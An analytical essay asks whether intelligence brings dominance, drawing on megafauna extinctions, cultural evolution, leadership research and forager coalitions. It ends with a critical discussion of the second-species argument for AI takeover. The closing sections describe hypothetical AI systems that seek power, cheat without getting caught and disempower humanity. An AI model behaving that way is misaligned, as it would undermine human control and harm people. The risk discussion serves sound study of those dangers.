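Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020), in *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, collected the last known dates of 351 mammal species that have died out in the past 126,000 years. They built models in which the extinction rate depended on one variable, such as human population or global temperature, and compared the simulated extinctions with the real ones. The model based on human population was 96% accurate, while the temperature model was 64% accurate, only slightly better than the 59% of a model with a constant extinction rate.

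The 96% measures how well human numbers fit the extinction record, not the share of extinctions that people caused. Human numbers and total extinctions both rose over the period, so many other quantities that rose at the right times would also have fitted well. The area of land people occupied fitted slightly better, at 97%. The geographical pattern is stronger evidence, because it is harder to explain by two things happening to increase together.

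Surviving species also declined. Bergman, Pedersen and colleagues (2023), in *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, used genomes to estimate the past populations of 139 living species of large mammal. More than 90% declined severely, starting between 76,000 and 32,000 years ago, and heavier species declined more.

The best current case that climate drove the decline of large animals comes from North America. Stewart, Carleton and Groucutt (2021), in *Climate change, not human population growth, correlates with Late Quaternary megafauna declines*, used the number of radiocarbon-dated remains from each period to estimate how many people and large animals were alive. Because radiocarbon dates are uncertain, they generated many possible sequences of events that fitted the dates and analysed each one. Between 15,000 and 11,700 years ago, large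 animals became scarcer when the climate cooled. The number of large animals was not consistently related to the number of people, whether the researchers grouped all the species together or separated them by type and region.

Critics replied that no accurate measure of human population exists for that period. Stewart and colleagues defended their conclusion in their 2022 reply, and they can point out that unreliable data should have hidden the link with climate too. But a Greenland ice core records past temperatures far more precisely than scattered hearths and skeletons record human numbers, so poor data would hide a link with people more easily than a link with climate. A few hunters could also have exterminated mammoths by killing slightly too many every year, without human and mammoth populations rising and falling in opposite directions.

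The climate explanation is harder to defend outside North America because the same species had survived many earlier ice ages, some of them colder. Svenning and colleagues note that elephants or their relatives had lived in Europe for 18 million years and in North America for 16 million, through repeated climate upheavals, before disappearing around the end of the last ice age. Temperate and tropical species also died out, although cold-adapted animals such as the woolly mammoth get most of the attention.

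Some evidence for hunting is also weaker than it looks. Múlt-kor's *Mégsem a túlvadászat okozhatta a mamutok kipusztulását* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes research suggesting that people may have used the stone tools found beside the bones of giant North American mammals for scavenging as well as hunting. In Australia, archaeologists have found no kill sites. Old sites often leave no trace, and the elephant calculation suggests that there need not have been many kills, but direct evidence, such as a spear among the bones, would strengthen the case for blaming hunters there.

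Researchers still disagree about whether people or climate caused the extinction of many large animals. *The state of the late Quaternary megafauna extinction debate* (2025) reviews 360 papers, of which 82 attribute the extinctions mainly to people, 82 mainly to climate and 71 to both. Most of the others name no main cause. Papers in ecology journals favour people over climate as the cause by about two to one, while those in journals on the geology of the ice ages favour climate by the same margin. Most archaeology papers do not choose between the two. Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the area studied. Global studies overwhelmingly attribute the extinctions to people, while studies of Eurasia and the Arctic more often attribute them to climate.

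The worldwide studies deserve more weight on the general question, because a local change in climate cannot explain why losses followed human arrival in so many places at such different times. People were probably the main cause of the global pattern, and climate probably made some populations easier to wipe out, but there is no reliable estimate of the human share.

### Large brains without control

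If individual intelligence gave humans this power, other hominins with brains like ours should have had it too. Neanderthals had brains nearly as large as those of *Homo sapiens* living at the same time, and they hunted animals as large as elephants. Yet straight-tusked elephants survived for tens of thousands of years after Neanderthals butchered dozens of them in Germany, and the Neanderthals themselves disappeared about 40,000 years ago.

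Population size may explain the Neanderthals' disappearance better than intelligence does. *Genomic patterns in the widespread Eurasian lynx* cites estimates that modern humans, who spread across Eurasia from about 45,000 years ago, came to outnumber the people they replaced about ten to one. Neanderthals lived in small, scattered groups and often had children with relatives. In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated such populations and found that inbreeding, difficulty in finding mates and bad luck might have been enough to wipe them out, even without competition from modern humans. Most people alive today still carry some Neanderthal DNA.

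Neanderthals could still have been less intelligent in ways that brain size does not reveal. Eiluned Pearce, Chris Stringer and Robin Dunbar argued in 2013 that Neanderthals had larger eyes and heavier bodies, so they used more of the brain for vision and movement and had less left for social life. The argument relies on very uncertain estimates of the size of brain regions from skulls. Neanderthals therefore do not disprove the idea that individual intelligence brings control, but they make brain size a poor explanation of why modern humans outlasted them.

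*Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago with a brain about as large as it is today, but Andermann and colleagues find no increase in the worldwide extinction rate before about 64,000 years ago. They date later increases to between 16,000 and 9,500 years ago, between 2,300 and 600 years ago, and in the past two centuries. Average brain size did not grow over those three periods, and if anything it has shrunk since the Ice Age.

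People may have had some effect earlier. Barkai (2026), in *Prey size and putatively fat-rich prey decline*, examined animal remains that people left at sites in South Africa and Lesotho over a quarter of a million years. Animals weighing more than a tonne made up about half the weight of prey in the earlier part of the record and 8% in the later part. Hunters may have made these animals scarce, but the early sites are mostly on the coast and the late ones inland, which makes the samples hard to compare.

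The brain also kept changing shape after it reached its modern size. Simon Neubauer and colleagues reported in 2018 that the human braincase became as round as it is today only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. An improvement in thinking at that time could explain the first rise in extinctions, but not the later rises, when people's way of life changed much more than their brains did.

Madagascar is a clearer case. People may have reached the island thousands of years before its largest animals died out. According to *Patterns of late Holocene and historical extinctions on Madagascar* (2025), a drying climate began the decline in the driest region, but the spread of farming and herding drove the large animals to extinction across the island. Herders could displace wild animals without being more intelligent than the foragers before them, because their cattle and way of life left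 less room for those animals.

### Knowledge that nobody could invent alone

Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich offered a rival explanation in 2011, partly in response to the theory of the cognitive niche. They argued that humans adapt to so many places because they learn from one another, and that no individual is clever enough to work out alone what a foraging group knows. In their account, cumulative culture does not require learners to understand why a technique works, because they can copy successful people.

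Henrich likes to cite explorers who starved where local people lived well. In 1861 Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers later made their own nardoo meal, probably incorrectly, and badly prepared nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died, but King survived after the Yandruwandha took him in.

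The explorers were no less intelligent than the Yandruwandha, so they differed mostly in what they knew. The story is weaker evidence about how the Yandruwandha first learned to prepare nardoo. Somebody may have reasoned it out, or many people may have made small changes and kept the ones that seemed to make them feel better. The explorers went hungry among the Yandruwandha for only a few months, which is too short a time to test either possibility.

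If knowledge depends on many minds, a people that becomes small and isolated should lose some of it. Henrich argued in 2004 that this had happened in Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from the Australian mainland more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of perhaps 4,000. The archaeological record suggests that Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools and eating fish. In Henrich's model, every learner tries to copy the most skilled person, and average skill changes in each generation by

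−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Here *N* is the number of learners, *α* is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and *β* is how much the copies vary. Most learners do worse than their model, but in a large population someone is likely to do better by luck or insight, and the next generation copies that person. Skill therefore improves only if

*N* > *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

If *α* is eight times *β*, a population needs about 1,670 learners to keep improving. If the skill is harder and *α* is nine times *β*, it needs about 4,550. An island of 4,000 people would keep the easier skill and gradually lose the harder one.

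Archaeologists dispute both the history and the model. Tasmanians may have given up fishing because seals and shellfish provided more food for less work. Dwight Read argued in 2006 that the complexity of foragers' tools depends on their environment and that population size has little effect. Vaesen and other critics added in 2016 that the model makes unrealistic assumptions, including that everyone can identify and copy the most skilled person. The critics are right that Tasmania is weak evidence, since it is one island and nobody knows why its people stopped fishing.

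Experiments provide better-controlled evidence. Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues had people learn to recreate a picture with unfamiliar software and write instructions for the next generation of participants. After ten generations, even the least skilled participant who had learned from five people did better than the most skilled participant who had learned from one.

In 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a technology without understanding how it works. Volunteers tried to make a wheel roll faster down a track by moving weights along its four spokes. Each had five attempts and then passed their last two designs, with their speeds, to the next person in a chain of five. The wheels got faster along the chain, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be faster. When participants could also pass on a written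 theory, the people who received it understood the wheel no better overall, and the theories tended to narrow the range of designs they tried.

In 2021, François Osiurak and colleagues partly repeated the experiment and found that understanding did improve along with the wheel. Together, the two results suggest that a device can get better before its makers understand it, but that understanding may follow and help. A wheel with four weights is also so simple that trial and error can improve it in a few attempts, while producing a boat that way would take far longer.

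### Does culture need clever people?

Culture could explain human control and still depend on intelligence. A learner has to notice what a skilled person is trying to do, and a teacher has to notice what the learner does not know. In tests by Herrmann and colleagues, children were far better than chimpanzees at copying a demonstration. On this view, mind-modelling gave people control indirectly, by letting knowledge accumulate.

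*The origins of human cumulative culture* (Migliano and Vinicius, 2022) gives social structure a larger role. Young chimpanzees seldom get close enough to watch a high-ranking adult work, because adults other than their mothers may not tolerate them. A male chimpanzee may see about 20 other males use tools in his lifetime, while a hunter-gatherer may see over 300. Hunter-gatherer families move camp every 16 days on average, often to live with people who are not relatives, and take their skills with them.

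These networks hold more knowledge than any one person could remember. Migliano and Vinicius describe a group of BaYaka foragers in Congo who between them knew 32 medicinal plants, though no one knew them all. Connections between groups also help people combine techniques, but too much contact can make everyone adopt the same one. Derex and Boyd found in an experiment that partly connected groups produced more complex solutions than fully connected ones. In simulations based on the networks of the BaYaka and of Agta foragers in the Philippines, moving between camps also sped up major inventions.

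Migliano and Vinicius think this way of life came first and led humans to evolve skills for teaching and sharing goals. They suggest that *Homo sapiens* outdid Neanderthals because they had better networks, and that individuals of the two groups did not differ in ability. Neanderthal inbreeding fits this, since isolated groups exchange few mates and probably few ideas. But this evidence is indirect, and living foragers may be better connected than people were 100,000 years ago.

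Their explanation of the difference between humans and apes is less convincing. The demonstrators in Herrmann's tests were people who wanted the chimpanzees to watch, so the chimpanzees cannot have stayed away out of fear of a high-ranking chimpanzee. Unfamiliarity with human habits may have lowered the chimpanzees' scores, but the gap between them and humans is very large. Social structure probably determined how much knowledge different human populations built up, but some difference in ability separates any human population from chimpanzees.

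Intelligence was probably necessary for human control over other species, because without it people could not have built up so much knowledge. But the first 200,000 years of our species suggest that it was not enough. A child born 50,000 years ago would probably have learned to drive a tractor as easily as a child born today. The growth in human power after that early period came mainly from accumulated knowledge and larger populations.

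### Where human control fails

People have much less control over many smaller creatures. They have tried for centuries to get rid of cockroaches and rats in their homes. Rats in Scotland had evolved resistance to the poison warfarin by 1958, less than ten years after it came into use, and bacteria have repeatedly evolved resistance to antibiotics. Humans have the advantage of inventing faster than other species can evolve, but this advantage is smaller against bacteria, which can produce a new generation in under an hour, and against insects that lay hundreds of eggs.

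People have since overcome some of these failures. They have eradicated smallpox and the cattle disease rinderpest, and they have cleared rats from the island of South Georgia. This required vaccines, aircraft and large organizations. Individual intelligence, however great, would not have been enough without the knowledge of how to make them.

Among nonhuman animals, greater intelligence does not obviously bring control over other species. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk* points out that elephants are far more intelligent than moths but do not seem to have dominated them. This is a weak counterexample, because elephants and moths hardly compete and an elephant would gain nothing by controlling moths. The forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* gives a better one. Chimpanzees are probably more intelligent than leopards and would benefit greatly from being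 rid of them, but leopards still kill chimpanzees.

Chimpanzees can recognize danger and call for help, but they have not built up the weapons and shared knowledge to drive leopards out of a forest. Leopard marks on the jaws of early hominins suggest that they were in the same position. If intelligence increases control only above some threshold, we should expect many clever animals with little control and then one species with a great deal. But only one lineage has crossed the proposed threshold, so we can't tell whether intelligence, language, free hands or some combination of them allowed it to do so.

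### Might intelligence be a short-lived advantage?

In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that it is too early to call general intelligence an evolutionary success. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and photosynthetic cyanobacteria have existed for billions of years. The survivors of the asteroid impact 66 million years ago were mostly small animals that ate many kinds of food or sheltered in burrows or water. Brain size is not among the traits that researchers found to matter. Within 300,000 years, humans have invented nuclear weapons and other means of destroying themselves.

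Comparing humans with horseshoe crabs is unfair because it sets one species against a whole group. No single species of horseshoe crab has lasted 450 million years, and mammals as a group have lasted about 200 million. Klotz also admits a survivorship bias, since countless lineages without intelligence died out and we notice the few that survived.

Human survival so far is equally poor evidence that intelligence helps. Andermann and colleagues cite an estimate that North American mammals went extinct at an average rate of 0.249 per species per million years. At that rate, the chance that a species lasts 300,000 years is

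*e*^(−0.249 × 0.3) ≈ 0.93

Nearly any mammal species would have survived as long as ours has, so Klotz is right that the human record is too short to settle the matter. But this is no more reason to think intelligence is harmful than to think it is useful.

Klotz's evidence of harm is mixed. Birds with relatively large brains die at lower rates, but mammals with large brains are at greater risk of extinction because they have long pregnancies and few young. Much of the present danger to mammals comes from people, so the mammal finding may mainly show that slow-breeding animals do badly alongside humans, as mammoths did.

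Klotz also claims that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that endangers the species that has it. Cyanobacteria are a possible exception. More than two billion years ago, they filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life then, and some geologists think the change set off an ice age that froze nearly the whole Earth. Human weapons are still unusual because they could do their damage so quickly and because a few people could decide to use them.

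Klotz's argument is about how long intelligence keeps a species alive, which is separate from how much power it brings. Even if Klotz is right, a species could control all others for ten thousand years and then destroy itself. The objection Klotz finds most compelling is that only an intelligent species could prevent a catastrophe such as an asteroid impact. Klotz replies that no species has shown that it can prevent its own extinction, and that intelligence has so far produced dangers faster than remedies. The first reply became weaker in 2022, when NASA used a spacecraft to change the orbit of a small asteroid. The second is harder to answer, because nobody has a comparable remedy for nuclear war.

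## Intelligence and rank within groups

Intelligence may have helped humans gain control over other species, but within human groups clever people often take orders from less clever ones. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun write in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, an article in Scientific American, that "those who seek positions of power are rarely the smartest among us."

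This remark about social rank combines three questions: whether intelligence makes people want rank, whether it helps them get it, and whether the people at the top are the most intelligent in the group. Intelligence can help people gain rank a great deal even if those at the top are not the most intelligent. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees. Those in the most intelligent tenth each have a 3% chance of becoming a manager, and everyone else has a 1% chance. On average, 3 managers will come from the most intelligent 100 employees and 9 from the other 900, so three-quarters of the managers will come from outside the top tenth even though being in it triples a person's chances.

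The same thing happens with a correlation. If intelligence and rank both follow a bell curve, the average IQ of people at a given rank is

100 + 15 × *r* × *z*

Here *r* is the correlation between intelligence and rank, and *z* is how many standard deviations the rank lies above the average. A standard deviation is a measure of spread, equal to 15 points on the IQ scale. For the highest-ranked of 1,000 people, *z* is about 3.24. If *r* is 0.27, that person's expected IQ is about 113, while the most intelligent of the 1,000 will have an IQ of about 149.

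### Wanting to be in charge

Personality researchers use "dominance" differently, to mean a person's tendency to take charge of others. Stanek and Ones (2023) estimated its correlation with intelligence at 0.09, using data from more than 418,000 people. This link is so weak that people who are more intelligent than 84% of the population are, on average, only slightly more dominant than the typical person.

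People can also want to lead without being domineering, for example because they find the work interesting. Bergner (2020), in *Being Smart Is Not Enough*, tested 231 students and found that cognitive ability predicted their intention to become business leaders two years later. She notes that several earlier studies, some large or long-running, suggested no simple link, but a recent meta-analysis, which combined the results of many studies, found one. Badura, Grijalva and colleagues (2020), in *Motivation to lead*, combined 100 studies and concluded that the motivation to lead partly explains why cognitive ability is associated with leadership. Intelligence may therefore make people a little more eager to lead, but it hardly makes them more domineering.

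*Up to You and up to Them* cites a meta-analysis in which motivation to lead predicted who became a leader, but *Be careful what you wish for* reports that people give less status to those they think want it. Ambitious people may therefore do best by hiding their ambition, which takes some social skill.

### Getting ahead

In 2004 the psychologists Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples and estimated the correlation between intelligence and leadership at 0.27, the figure used in the calculation above. They had adjusted it upwards for imperfect measurement and for samples in which everyone had similar ability. The correlation was higher in studies that relied on other people's impressions of a leader's intelligence than in those that used written tests. The correlation between tested intelligence and how effective a leader seemed to others was only 0.17. People may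 assume that someone in charge must be clever, so impressions are weaker evidence than tests.

Even when intelligence is tested, leading others might improve a person's score, or a privileged upbringing might raise both score and rank. Testing people in childhood avoids the first problem. In *Childhood General Cognitive Ability Predicts Leadership Role Occupancy*, Daly, Egan and O'Reilly (2015) followed 17,000 working Britons in two groups. Each standard deviation of childhood ability was associated with an average increase of 6.2 percentage points in the chance of holding a leadership role. In the second group, 27.8% of people with high ability held such roles, compared with 15.1% of those with low ability. They also found that people with higher ability supervised more employees, and that education explained part of the link.

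Sweden has the best data on high-ranking people, because for decades its army tested nearly all young men at about 18. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked the men's intelligence and leadership scores, both on a scale from 1 to 9, to their later political careers. Psychologists based the leadership score on an interview about qualities such as social maturity and emotional stability.

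| Swedish men born 1951–1980 | Average cognitive score | Average leadership score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole population | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| Nominated for a local council but not elected | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Elected to a local council | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| Members of parliament | 6.7 | 6.8 |

Scores rise at every step, and family background explains only part of the rise. On the cognitive test, elected politicians' lead over their own siblings was 70% as large as their lead over the population. The two columns are not fully independent, because the psychologists saw each man's cognitive result before they interviewed him.

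Doctors, not politicians, had the highest cognitive scores of the professions that Dal Bó and colleagues compared. Academic economists and political scientists also outscored mayors on the cognitive test, but had some of the lowest leadership scores.

### The very top

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same army tests to study 1.3 million men, of whom about 26,000 became chief executives. The median head of a large company ranked above 83% of the population in intelligence, 92% in the interview and 74% in height. Fewer than one in five heads of large companies were among the most intelligent 5% of men.

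Adams and colleagues also estimated how much each trait contributed to becoming a chief executive. The interview score received 58% of the weight, intelligence 31% and height 12%. By these weights, an extra centimetre of height was worth about as much as 0.9 of an IQ point. Even on the three traits combined, more than 60,000 men outscored the median chief executive of a large company. About 18,000 of them had gone into management, over 100 times the number of chief executive posts at large companies. Most men who scored this well therefore never ran a large company, and lack of interest in management cannot fully explain why.

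Founders and heirs who ran family firms scored about half a standard deviation lower on the cognitive test than chief executives of companies that no family owned. Heirs can hold a high rank because a parent built the company.

Researchers disagree about whether average intelligence keeps rising with pay among the highest earners. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,387 men in Sweden and found that average ability stopped rising at a salary of about 600,000 kronor ($57,300) a year, according to Fortune (2023). The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men who earned just less than them. Linköping University (2023) reports that differences in prestige among top occupations, such as judge, professor and member of parliament, were also unrelated to cognitive ability.

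Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, repeated the analysis with Finnish army tests and found no plateau. Average ability rose faster near the top of the earnings distribution, and he could not explain why the two countries differed. But even in Finland, the average man in the top 1% of earners scored at about the 80th percentile, and only 29% had the highest score on the nine-point scale. In both countries, then, the best-paid are not simply the cleverest. Pay is also an imperfect measure of rank, since a surgeon may earn more than a mayor but have authority over far fewer people.

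High intelligence may make some leaders less effective. Fradera (2017) describes a study by John Antonakis and colleagues of 379 mid-level leaders in 30 countries, whose average IQ was 111. Ratings of their leadership rose with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120 and then fell, possibly because very clever leaders propose ideas their colleagues find hard to follow. The ratings came from the leaders' colleagues, so they do not show whether the cleverest leaders made worse decisions.

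### Leaders without companies or parliaments

Large organizations are recent, and rank may have depended on other qualities in the societies where humans evolved. The anthropologist Christopher von Rueden and colleagues studied leaders elected by the Tsimane, who forage and grow crops in Bolivia. These leaders were physically strong and had more relatives and exchange partners than other people. Groups whose leaders were strong, trusted and well supported by kin performed better, but only if the members had worked together before.

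Knowledge also seems to matter. Zachary Garfield and colleagues analysed more than 1,200 ethnographic passages about leaders in 59 mostly non-industrial societies and found that ethnographers commonly described leaders as intelligent or knowledgeable. But these descriptions reflect reputations, so they have the same problem as the impressions of intelligence in Judge's data.

Strength and knowledge can lead to different kinds of rank. *Rebels with a cause?* distinguishes dominance, in which a person gains rank by force or threats, from prestige, in which others willingly defer to someone they respect. A skilled tracker may decide where a hunt goes because his companions trust his judgement, even though he can't force anyone to come. Intelligence probably helps more with prestige, because people benefit from following someone who is usually right.

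### Rank and cognition in animals

In other animals, even the direction of the link varies between studies. Ellis Langley and colleagues had 18 male pheasants learn which of two locations held food, and the higher-ranking birds did better. Ella Cole and John Quinn found the reverse in wild great tits: the birds that were worst at competing for places at a feeder were better at solving problems in captivity. Birds that can find food others cannot reach may have less need to compete, or weak competitors may have had to become inventive. Sarah Benson-Amram and Kay Holekamp gave wild spotted hyenas a steel puzzle box with meat inside and found that rank made no significant difference to success. But only nine of the 62 hyenas opened the box, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

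Rank can also affect test results. Christine Drea and Kim Wallen trained a colony of 55 rhesus monkeys to find food by colour, and tested high-ranking and low-ranking families both together and apart. The low-ranking monkeys did well when the high-ranking ones were absent and badly when they were present. They had learned the colours but did not use what they knew in front of their superiors. Anyone who had tested only the whole colony would have concluded that intelligent monkeys gain high rank. Testing animals separately avoids this mistake, but low rank could still impair learning over the long term through stress or poor food. To find out whether differences in intelligence or rank come first, researchers would have to test animals before they formed a hierarchy.

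Other traits may predict rank better than cognition does. *Facial Width-To-Height Ratio Relates to Alpha Status and Assertive Personality* links relatively wide faces in capuchin monkeys to top rank and assertiveness. But the people who rated assertiveness already knew the monkeys, so their ratings may partly reflect rank.

### Coalitions against the strong

An individual who is stronger or cleverer than every other member of the group can still lose to several of them together. At Arnhem Zoo in the 1970s, the primatologist Frans de Waal watched a chimpanzee called Luit take the top position from an older male, Yeroen. Yeroen could not win it back alone, so he supported a younger male, Nikkie, and together they displaced Luit. Nikkie became the top male but depended on Yeroen's support to keep that position.

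Human foragers form much larger coalitions. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm collected accounts from dozens of small societies and concluded that their members want to dominate others about as much as people anywhere do, but want even more to avoid being dominated. They therefore act together against anyone who tries to take control, an arrangement Boehm called a reverse dominance hierarchy. They may begin with ridicule, and expel or kill the offender only if he persists. Richard Lee recorded an extreme case among the Ju/'hoansi, where members of a community together killed a man named /Twi who had already killed several people. The resulting equality, which Whiten and Erdal count as part of the socio-cognitive niche, depends on this enforcement.

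Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, simulated how such coalitions could arise among selfish individuals. Each of 15 males has a score that combines his drive and ability to dominate with his resentment of being dominated. The score rises from zero at birth to a peak at age 25 and falls back to zero at 50, when he dies. Males can join forces through gossip, which lets them share their resentment and plan to help one another. A coalition of *N* members has the score

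*γ* × (sum of the members' scores), where *γ* = *γ*max / (1 + (*N*/150)²)

*γ*max represents how well the population can use language. The divisor reflects the growing effort of keeping up with more people. A male joins a coalition only if he raises its score and the coalition ranks above him.

Suppose the top male's score is three times the average. All 15 males together outrank him if 15*γ* is greater than 3, or *γ* is greater than 0.2. In a typical simulation, a single male always ruled while *γ*max was low. At about 0.15, the coalition of all 15 began to take over occasionally, and above about 0.35 it ruled permanently. When Calmettes and Weiss added members who might not do their share, these takeovers began at about 0.18.

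Total equality is rather easy to reach in the model. With only 15 males, the penalty for a larger coalition reduces its score by just 1%, so recruiting another member is nearly always worthwhile. The model also leaves out women, and the equality Calmettes and Weiss describe among living foragers is mainly among male hunters. Calmettes and Weiss predict that equality had to come before people could safely use tools as weapons, whereas Bingham proposed that weapons came first. The simulation does not show which order is right, because it assumes that language was already improving without explaining why.

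The model shows how greater ability across a group can reduce the power of its strongest member. Every male in it has the same language skill, and as that skill improves, the top male loses his position although he is as strong and aggressive as before. If human social intelligence grew in this way, it may have made individual rule harder while making the band better at hunting, since a group that can unite against a bully can also surround a herd of horses. Coalitions are therefore evidence for the value of coordination and against the assumption that the most capable individual will rule.

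The advantage of numbers has limits. By the model's formula, a coalition of 1,500 average males would be no stronger than one of 15, because the effort of keeping up with so many people would cancel out their extra strength. Calmettes and Weiss point out that hierarchies commonly return once bands combine into chiefdoms and states. A capable leader can also build a coalition of his own, as Yeroen did for Nikkie, and then use it against everyone else.

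Intelligence does not add up across people as strength does. Fifteen people can overpower one who is twice as strong as any of them, but fifteen average chess players cannot beat a grandmaster by voting on the moves. In 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov won an online game against more than 50,000 people, who voted on their moves with advice from strong young players. But a band can still restrain its cleverest member, because he has to sleep, eat and hunt among people who could kill him.

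## The argument from human dominance to machine dominance

A machine does not sleep or eat, so the methods that restrain a bully in a foraging band might not restrain an artificial intelligence (AI). People who worry about AI often compare it to another species instead. Gorillas are much stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people do to the forests they live in. If people have this power because they are more intelligent, machines more intelligent than people might decide humanity's future in the same way. This second-species argument relies on the last of the five claims in the popular story, that intelligence brings dominance in general.

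### The premises and who defends them

Katja Grace and others at AI Impacts set out the argument in three steps:

1. Humans control other animals mainly because humans have superior cognitive abilities.
2. If another "species" with still better cognitive abilities appears, humans will therefore lose control over the future, which will lose most of its value.
3. AI will be that species.

The second step turns an explanation of one case into a rule. It also adds a judgement that needs its own defence, since a future that humans did not control could still be good. The phrase "cognitive abilities" is also vague. Grace and her co-authors point out that a calculator does sums better than any person without dominating anyone, so a defender of the argument has to specify which abilities matter.

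In a 2015 talk, the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked why chimpanzees or Neanderthals had never flicked humanity's off switch, although they had reason to. He answered that people anticipate threats and plan around them, and that a machine far more intelligent than any person would do this much better. His version of the argument is the closest to the story about hunting, because it depends on predicting what an opponent will do.

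In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the question of whether people can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines the "gorilla problem". He thinks they might. Unlike gorillas, which had no chance to design humans, people can design the machines, and Russell proposes making them uncertain about what people want so that they have a reason to let people correct them or switch them off.

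In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that if machines become better than people at the tasks by which people maintain control, and do not want to obey, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species". This version avoids the calculator objection, but it makes the conclusion almost true by definition, because anything that is better than people at keeping control, and is not on their side, will probably end up in control. The dispute is then about whether machines will become that good and whether they will obey.

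Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares defend the boldest version of this argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe intelligence as humanity's special power and divide it into predicting the world and steering it towards chosen outcomes. Because developers train AI systems instead of designing them piece by piece, Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligent system would end up with strange goals that nobody had chosen. They argue that it could kill people without hating them, by using the resources they live on.

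Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls the comparison with other species "suggestive, but far from airtight". He notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the fate of mice has never depended on chimpanzees. He thinks it matters more that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can control many aspects of how they build AI. It is unclear whether they can control enough of it, since natural selection favoured humans who left more offspring but still produced a species that uses contraception.

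Carlsmith therefore uses the comparison only as background to an argument with six premises. By 2070, he argues, people will be able to build machines that plan, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks. They will have strong incentives to do so. Machines that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than machines that do but still look attractive to use. Some of the latter will seek power and do enormous damage, this will grow until nearly everyone is disempowered, and that outcome will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He gave each premise a probability, assuming that the ones before it were true, and multiplied them:

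0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In 2022 Carlsmith raised the total to more than 10%. The two lowest figures, both 40%, are for the difficulty of building safe machines and the failure to stop dangerous ones. Most of his doubt was therefore about what people will do, which the comparison with gorillas leaves out.

Hendrycks (2023) uses evolution differently in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Natural selection works on anything that varies, gets copied and differs in how well it spreads, which includes AI systems. Companies under pressure will adopt whichever systems bring the best results. A system with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", so it will tend to do better and spread.

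A small advantage could be enough if generations are short. Suppose systems that cut corners make up 1% of the total and spread 2% faster in each generation than the honest ones. They reach half the total when

1.02ⁿ = 99

or after about 232 generations. That takes 19 years with a new generation every month, and less than eight months with a new one every day.

But people choose which systems to copy, and this selection can also favour obedience, as it did when breeders selected foxes for tameness. If customers can detect dishonesty about as easily as the breeders could see which foxes bit, competition should favour honest systems. Otherwise Hendrycks's argument is strong, because customers who chose systems for their apparently good results would also be selecting for unnoticed cheating.

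### Machines and cumulative culture

Grace and her co-authors raise the objection that humans may control other species because they can communicate and store knowledge, rather than because individuals are clever. The starvation of the explorers at Cooper Creek supports this, as does the growth of human power long after brains had stopped growing. Carlsmith agrees that a single uneducated human without help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. If the objection is right, a machine cleverer than any person would not automatically outmatch humanity, which has accumulated knowledge over thousands of years.

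However, machines may be better at culture too. An expert needs years to train a student, and the student usually ends up knowing less. A developer can copy an AI system in minutes without losing anything. In Henrich's model of Tasmania, it takes thousands of learners to preserve a skill that a single learner could preserve with perfect copying.

Machines can also start with knowledge that people have accumulated. In Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of his 2025 book *What Is Intelligence?*, the Google researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes AI models as distillations of humanity's collective intelligence, because developers train them on what people have written. Burke and Wills died because they lacked local knowledge that a chatbot could have learned from its training data.

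This is a good reply, but copying only preserves knowledge. If every copy in Henrich's model is identical to the original, average skill stops falling, but it also stops rising because no learner does better than the teacher. Progress then has to come from new ideas and experiments, and some experiments take as long for a machine as for a person. Identical copies also have the same blind spots. Developers could avoid this by making the copies different, but they would then have to combine what the different versions learn.

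Some people think that language made the crucial difference between humans and apes, and that it could only make that difference once. Machines might then become brilliant without ever being as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. That is possible, but there is little reason to think that human brains are near the limit of what can be done with language. Bostrom has suggested that humans are probably the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilization, since they started one about as soon as they were able to. A brain also has to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts, as Carlsmith points out, while a machine can fill a warehouse.

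If culture is the main source of human power, the danger comes less from one brilliant machine than from a large population of machines that share what they learn. People could reduce that danger by limiting what the machines pass to one another, much as rising seas cut the Tasmanians off from the mainland, and still use each machine's work.

### Intelligence without the wish to dominate

Zador and LeCun object in Scientific American that intelligence helps achieve goals but does not set them, and "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They think people connect intelligence with domination because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank. Animals got their drive to survive from natural selection, which AI systems have not gone through. They add that female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while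 the males fight over mates, so the wish to dominate seems to be linked more to testosterone than to intelligence.

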